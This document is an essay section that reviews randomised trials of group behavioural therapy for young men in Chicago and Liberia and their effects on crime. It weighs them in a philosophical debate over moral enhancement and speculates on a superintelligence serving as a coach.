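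## Behavioural therapy for young men in Chicago and Liberia

Researchers in Chicago and Liberia have measured arrests, thefts and fights after courses of group therapy, whereas the chatbot experiments mostly measured opinions. Their trials bear on Harris's dispute with Persson and Savulescu about whether people can become good enough by ordinary learning. Harris points to racism, which he says education, public disapproval and the law have greatly reduced over the past century. Persson and Savulescu suspect that much anti-racism is a façade, and mention the violence in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. Their main argument is that people are weak-willed, so teaching them what is right doesn't ensure that they do it. They add that it would be "all well and good" if cognitive methods turned out to be enough.

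Aristotle thought that practice could close this gap. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that people become just by doing just things and brave by doing brave things, as builders learn by building. Bad practice can also make people worse, as building badly makes bad builders. Someone who only listens to arguments about virtue is like a patient who listens carefully to his doctor and then ignores the instructions. A boy who returns a lost wallet because his father is watching isn't yet honest, since an honest person does honest things for their own sake and from a settled character. But if the boy does such things often enough and comes to see why they matter, he may start doing them when nobody is watching.

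### Becoming a Man

Becoming a Man is a programme for teenage boys that the non-profit Youth Guidance developed in Chicago. In the first exercise, the group leader puts the boys in pairs, gives one boy in each pair a ball, and tells the other he has thirty seconds to get it. Nearly all the boys told to get the ball try to force open their partner's fist. The leader then points out that nobody asked for it. The boys usually say that asking wouldn't have worked, or would have made them look weak. But the boys who held the ball typically say they would have handed it over if asked, because "it's just a stupid ball".

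*Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2015) reports two randomised trials of the programme. The first, in 2009–10, involved 2,740 boys from 18 schools in poor districts. They were about 15 on average, and police had already arrested more than a third of them. Boys with a place could skip a class each week to attend up to 27 one-hour sessions, and some could also join after-school sports. The second trial, from 2013 to 2015, involved 2,064 boys and offered up to 45 sessions over two years.

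Heller and colleagues used school records to choose at random which boys would get an offer, and about half of those boys never came. They therefore compared all the boys who had an offer with all those who didn't, then scaled up the difference to estimate the effect on boys who attended at least once. The ranges below are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

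| Period | Violent-crime arrests per 100 comparable boys without the programme | Change for boys who took part |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, during the programme | 18.6 | −8.3 (−16.0 to −0.6) |
| First trial, the following year | 9.2 | +0.1 (−6.5 to +6.8) |
| Second trial, first year of the programme | 12.1 | −3.6 (−9.8 to +2.6) |
| Second trial, second year of the programme | 11.0 | −5.5 (−11.4 to +0.4) |
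| Both trials together, during the programme | 14.8 | −6.0 (−10.7 to −1.3) |

The arrest records cover only about ten months of the following year in the first trial and eight months of the second year in the second trial.

Heller and colleagues' headline figure is a fall of 45 to 50 per cent in violent-crime arrests. That figure excludes the first year of the second trial, when the fall was 30 per cent and could have been chance. Across both trials together, the fall was about 40 per cent. In the year after the first programme ended, the effect on these arrests had disappeared. The boys kept doing better at school. The share who graduated on time rose by about 7 percentage points from 38 per cent, though the confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 15 points.

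A third trial, in Chicago's juvenile detention centre, had more lasting results. The average boy there had about eight previous arrests. Some units held group therapy sessions twice a day, and boys who misbehaved had to write down what they had been thinking and what a camera would have seen. About 80 per cent of comparable boys in the ordinary units returned within 18 months of release. The therapy units reduced this by 16 percentage points, with a range of 3 to 30. They also had better-educated staff and a system of rewards, so the therapy may not account for the whole reduction.

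Heller and colleagues also had 490 boys from the second trial play a game in which each boy believed that a classmate had provoked him, and could retaliate by taking money from the classmate. When they could decide immediately, boys from the programme spent about 80 per cent longer deciding than the other boys. They took about as much money as the others. The programme seems to have taught them to stop and think, but there is little sign that it made them kinder.

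### Eight weeks in Monrovia

*Reducing Crime and Violence* (Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan, 2017) tested a similar therapy on 999 men in Monrovia, the capital of Liberia. Most of the men stole or sold drugs part-time, and 38 per cent had belonged to an armed group. Recruiters approached about 1,500 men, and a third of them refused. Half of those who agreed won a place in therapy through a public draw. After the course ended, a second, unexpected draw gave half of all the men $200, about three months' wages. The men therefore got therapy only, cash only, both or neither.

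The therapy lasted eight weeks. Groups of 20 men met three times a week, for three or four hours at a time, with two facilitators, most of whom had once been fighters or criminals. The researchers later asked the men about theft, drug selling, fights, weapons, arrests, aggression and abuse of their partners, and combined the answers into one score. A month after the cash draw, therapy alone had lowered the score by 0.25 standard deviations, and therapy with cash had lowered it by 0.31. Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years*, give the later results, in standard deviations, again with 95 per cent ranges:

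| | Therapy alone | Cash alone | Therapy and cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | −0.08 (−0.27 to +0.10) | +0.13 (−0.06 to +0.32) | −0.25 (−0.42 to −0.08) |
| After ten years | −0.20 (−0.41 to +0.01) | −0.08 (−0.28 to +0.13) | −0.25 (−0.45 to −0.04) |

These seemingly modest effects add up because the men stole so often. After ten years, men who had received neither therapy nor cash reported an average of 1.8 thefts or robberies in the previous fortnight. Men who had received only therapy reported about one fewer (range 0.2 to 1.7).

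The effect of therapy alone appeared to be greater after ten years than after one, but the increase could easily be chance. Blattman and colleagues call it significant in their abstract, although their own comparison gives a p-value of 0.41. It is still surprising that the effect hadn't disappeared. They asked 88 scholars to predict the ten-year results, and almost all of the 30 who replied expected therapy alone to have no effect.

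Nearly all the benefit came from the quarter of men who had been the most violent and criminal at the start. Therapy alone lowered their score by 0.91 standard deviations, and therapy with cash lowered it by 1.25. Citalopram, by contrast, mainly affected people who already had plenty of empathy. The therapy made no measurable difference to how the men treated their partners, and the researchers saw no evidence that it reduced violent deaths among the men.

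All of these results depend on what the men said about themselves. At the one-year survey, Liberian researchers spent several days getting to know 240 of them, then asked again about stealing, gambling, marijuana and homelessness. The two sets of answers agreed about 80 per cent of the time, and the men who had received therapy were no more likely to hide things than the others. This is a reason to trust the first-year answers, but a weaker reason to trust those the men gave nine years later.

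It also isn't clear how well such programmes work elsewhere. READI Chicago offered adult men at high risk of gun violence behavioural therapy and an 18-month job. After 20 months, researchers found no statistically significant change in their main measure of serious violence, although arrests for shootings and killings appeared to fall. Innovations for Poverty Action coordinated the research in Liberia, but six years after the first results, its *Best Bets* (2023) still listed therapy to reduce crime as only an "emerging" innovation. Summer jobs may be easier to copy. *When Scale and Replication Work* (Heller, 2022) reports that they consistently reduced young people's involvement with the criminal justice system, even when cities ran the programmes differently.

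### What the men did themselves

The Liberian programme sent men to banks and supermarkets, because many saw themselves as outcasts who didn't belong there. Suppose a guard at the bank tells one of them to clear off. The man's first thought is that the guard wants a fight. He has learned to notice this kind of thought, so he tries explaining that he only wants to ask about an account. The guard shoves him, and he shoves back. At the next session he tells the group, and they act out the scene. Somebody suggests that he wash and change his shirt before he tries again, and he goes back to the bank.

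A superintelligence could instead damp a young man's temper overnight. That would change how strongly he reacts everywhere, whereas the therapy trains him to check whether his reaction fits the situation. The staff in Chicago don't tell boys never to fight, because in some neighbourhoods a boy who won't fight back becomes an easy victim. They even say some boys aren't aggressive enough. As with the drugs, the problem is that no fixed level of aggression suits both the street and the classroom. The programme therefore teaches boys to recognise where they are.

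The man at the bank also knows what is happening to him. He can decide that the advice is foolish, or stop coming to therapy, as some men did. He could do neither if a superintelligence changed his temper while he slept.

Consent was better than in the Iowa and Michigan cases, but the men were still under some pressure. Most of the men in Monrovia had no fixed address, and a free course run by people who took an interest in them would have been hard to turn down. Other people designed the lessons and decided what a normal life looked like. The boys in detention had even less choice, because staff assigned them to their units. Blattman and colleagues point out that gangs and armies also use changes of appearance, practice and role models to turn young men into fighters. That is a good reason not to approve of a method just because it works through practice. But the men in Monrovia knew what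 the therapy was for and could leave, while recruits to armed groups often can't.

A man can undo the therapy by no longer practising what he learned. Men doing so may also explain why the effect on arrests faded in Chicago, though the researchers couldn't tell whether it did. An overnight change could be permanent, which would be better for the people he might otherwise hurt, but worse for him if the change was a mistake.

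### Does ordinary learning work well enough?

The trials weaken Persson and Savulescu's argument from weakness of will. The therapists trained the step from knowing what is right to doing it, which is where Harris says freedom lies, and didn't rely on telling the men that robbery was wrong. Ten years later, men who had received therapy and cash were still more patient by about 0.25 standard deviations, measured partly through games played for real money. Blattman and colleagues found no clear change in the men's values. If the men already disapproved of robbery, greater self-control would help them act on that view.

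Teaching people to slow down would do much less for the manager who plans to steal from her firm's pension fund. She has been preparing the transfer for some time, so slowing down won't stop her and might just make her steal more carefully.

The trials don't give Harris much support either. The boys without a place still had families, teachers and laws, which are the methods he recommends, yet police made about 15 arrests a year for violent crime for every 100 comparable boys. The programme reduced this to about 9 while it lasted. In Liberia, men who had received therapy alone were still committing more than 20 thefts or robberies a year each, if the fortnight covered by the survey was typical. Their victims could reasonably object to bearing this harm while the men learn self-control.

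Persson and Savulescu could also say that a 40 per cent reduction is far too little when one person can kill millions. In the earlier invented example, a million people together created a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year. Cutting that risk by 40 per cent would only lower the chance of catastrophe over a century from 63 per cent to 45 per cent.

So guided practice can change what people do without bypassing their judgement, but it is slow, it doesn't work on everyone, and people get hurt in the meantime. It would still be the obvious choice over drugs like those in the earlier experiments, since none of them has shown a comparable effect on crime. The choice would be much harder if a superintelligence could safely remove a man's violence in one night.

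### A superintelligence as teacher

A superintelligence could also make practice work better. In *Scope Challenges to Social Impact*, Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues (2021) explain that a programme like Becoming a Man can affect many of a boy's decisions, but is hard to offer to everyone because staff must work intensively with him, often for 15 or 20 hours. A superintelligence could give every boy a coach who was available on the evening after a fight. The coach could rehearse an argument with him by imitating the teacher who annoys him most and, like the Socratic assistant, ask what he thought was going on instead of telling him. It could also continue after the weekly sessions ended, as Blattman and colleagues suggest doing with cheap "booster" sessions.

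A superintelligence couldn't easily replace the people who run these programmes. The facilitators in Monrovia could show the men by their own example that a former fighter or criminal can live differently. In Chicago, the leader begins most sessions by talking about how his own life is going, and the boys then do the same. A machine has no such life to describe, so it might be more useful between meetings or as an adviser to the facilitators.

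A superintelligence could also help too much. If it told a boy through an earpiece what to say whenever someone insulted him, he would probably get into fewer fights, but he would mainly be learning to follow instructions. One way to check is to switch the earpiece off for a few months and see how he manages. The men in Monrovia went through a much longer version of this test, since their therapy ended about ten years before the final survey.

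A superintelligence that could predict a boy's response to every exercise might take over his part in the therapy without giving him any instructions. It could decide in advance what character he should have, as with Chuck, the murderer made kind overnight, and then choose the lessons that would produce it. To avoid this, it could agree the aims with him openly, let him choose some of the exercises, and accept that he might reach conclusions it didn't share.

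Practice also involves failure, and when a violent man fails, he may hurt someone. A superintelligence could prevent many of these injuries, which gives it an advantage over a human teacher. It could let him lose his temper in a role-play or an argument at the bank, but warn the victim or jam the gun if he tried to shoot someone. He would know that he had tried, and could talk about it at the next session. To do this, the superintelligence would have to watch him closely.

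Violence at home would be harder to prevent this way, because a man can hit his partner before anyone has time to intervene. The therapy in Liberia also made no measurable difference to it. A superintelligence could help his partner find somewhere safe to live, so that her safety didn't depend on how quickly he learned not to hit her.
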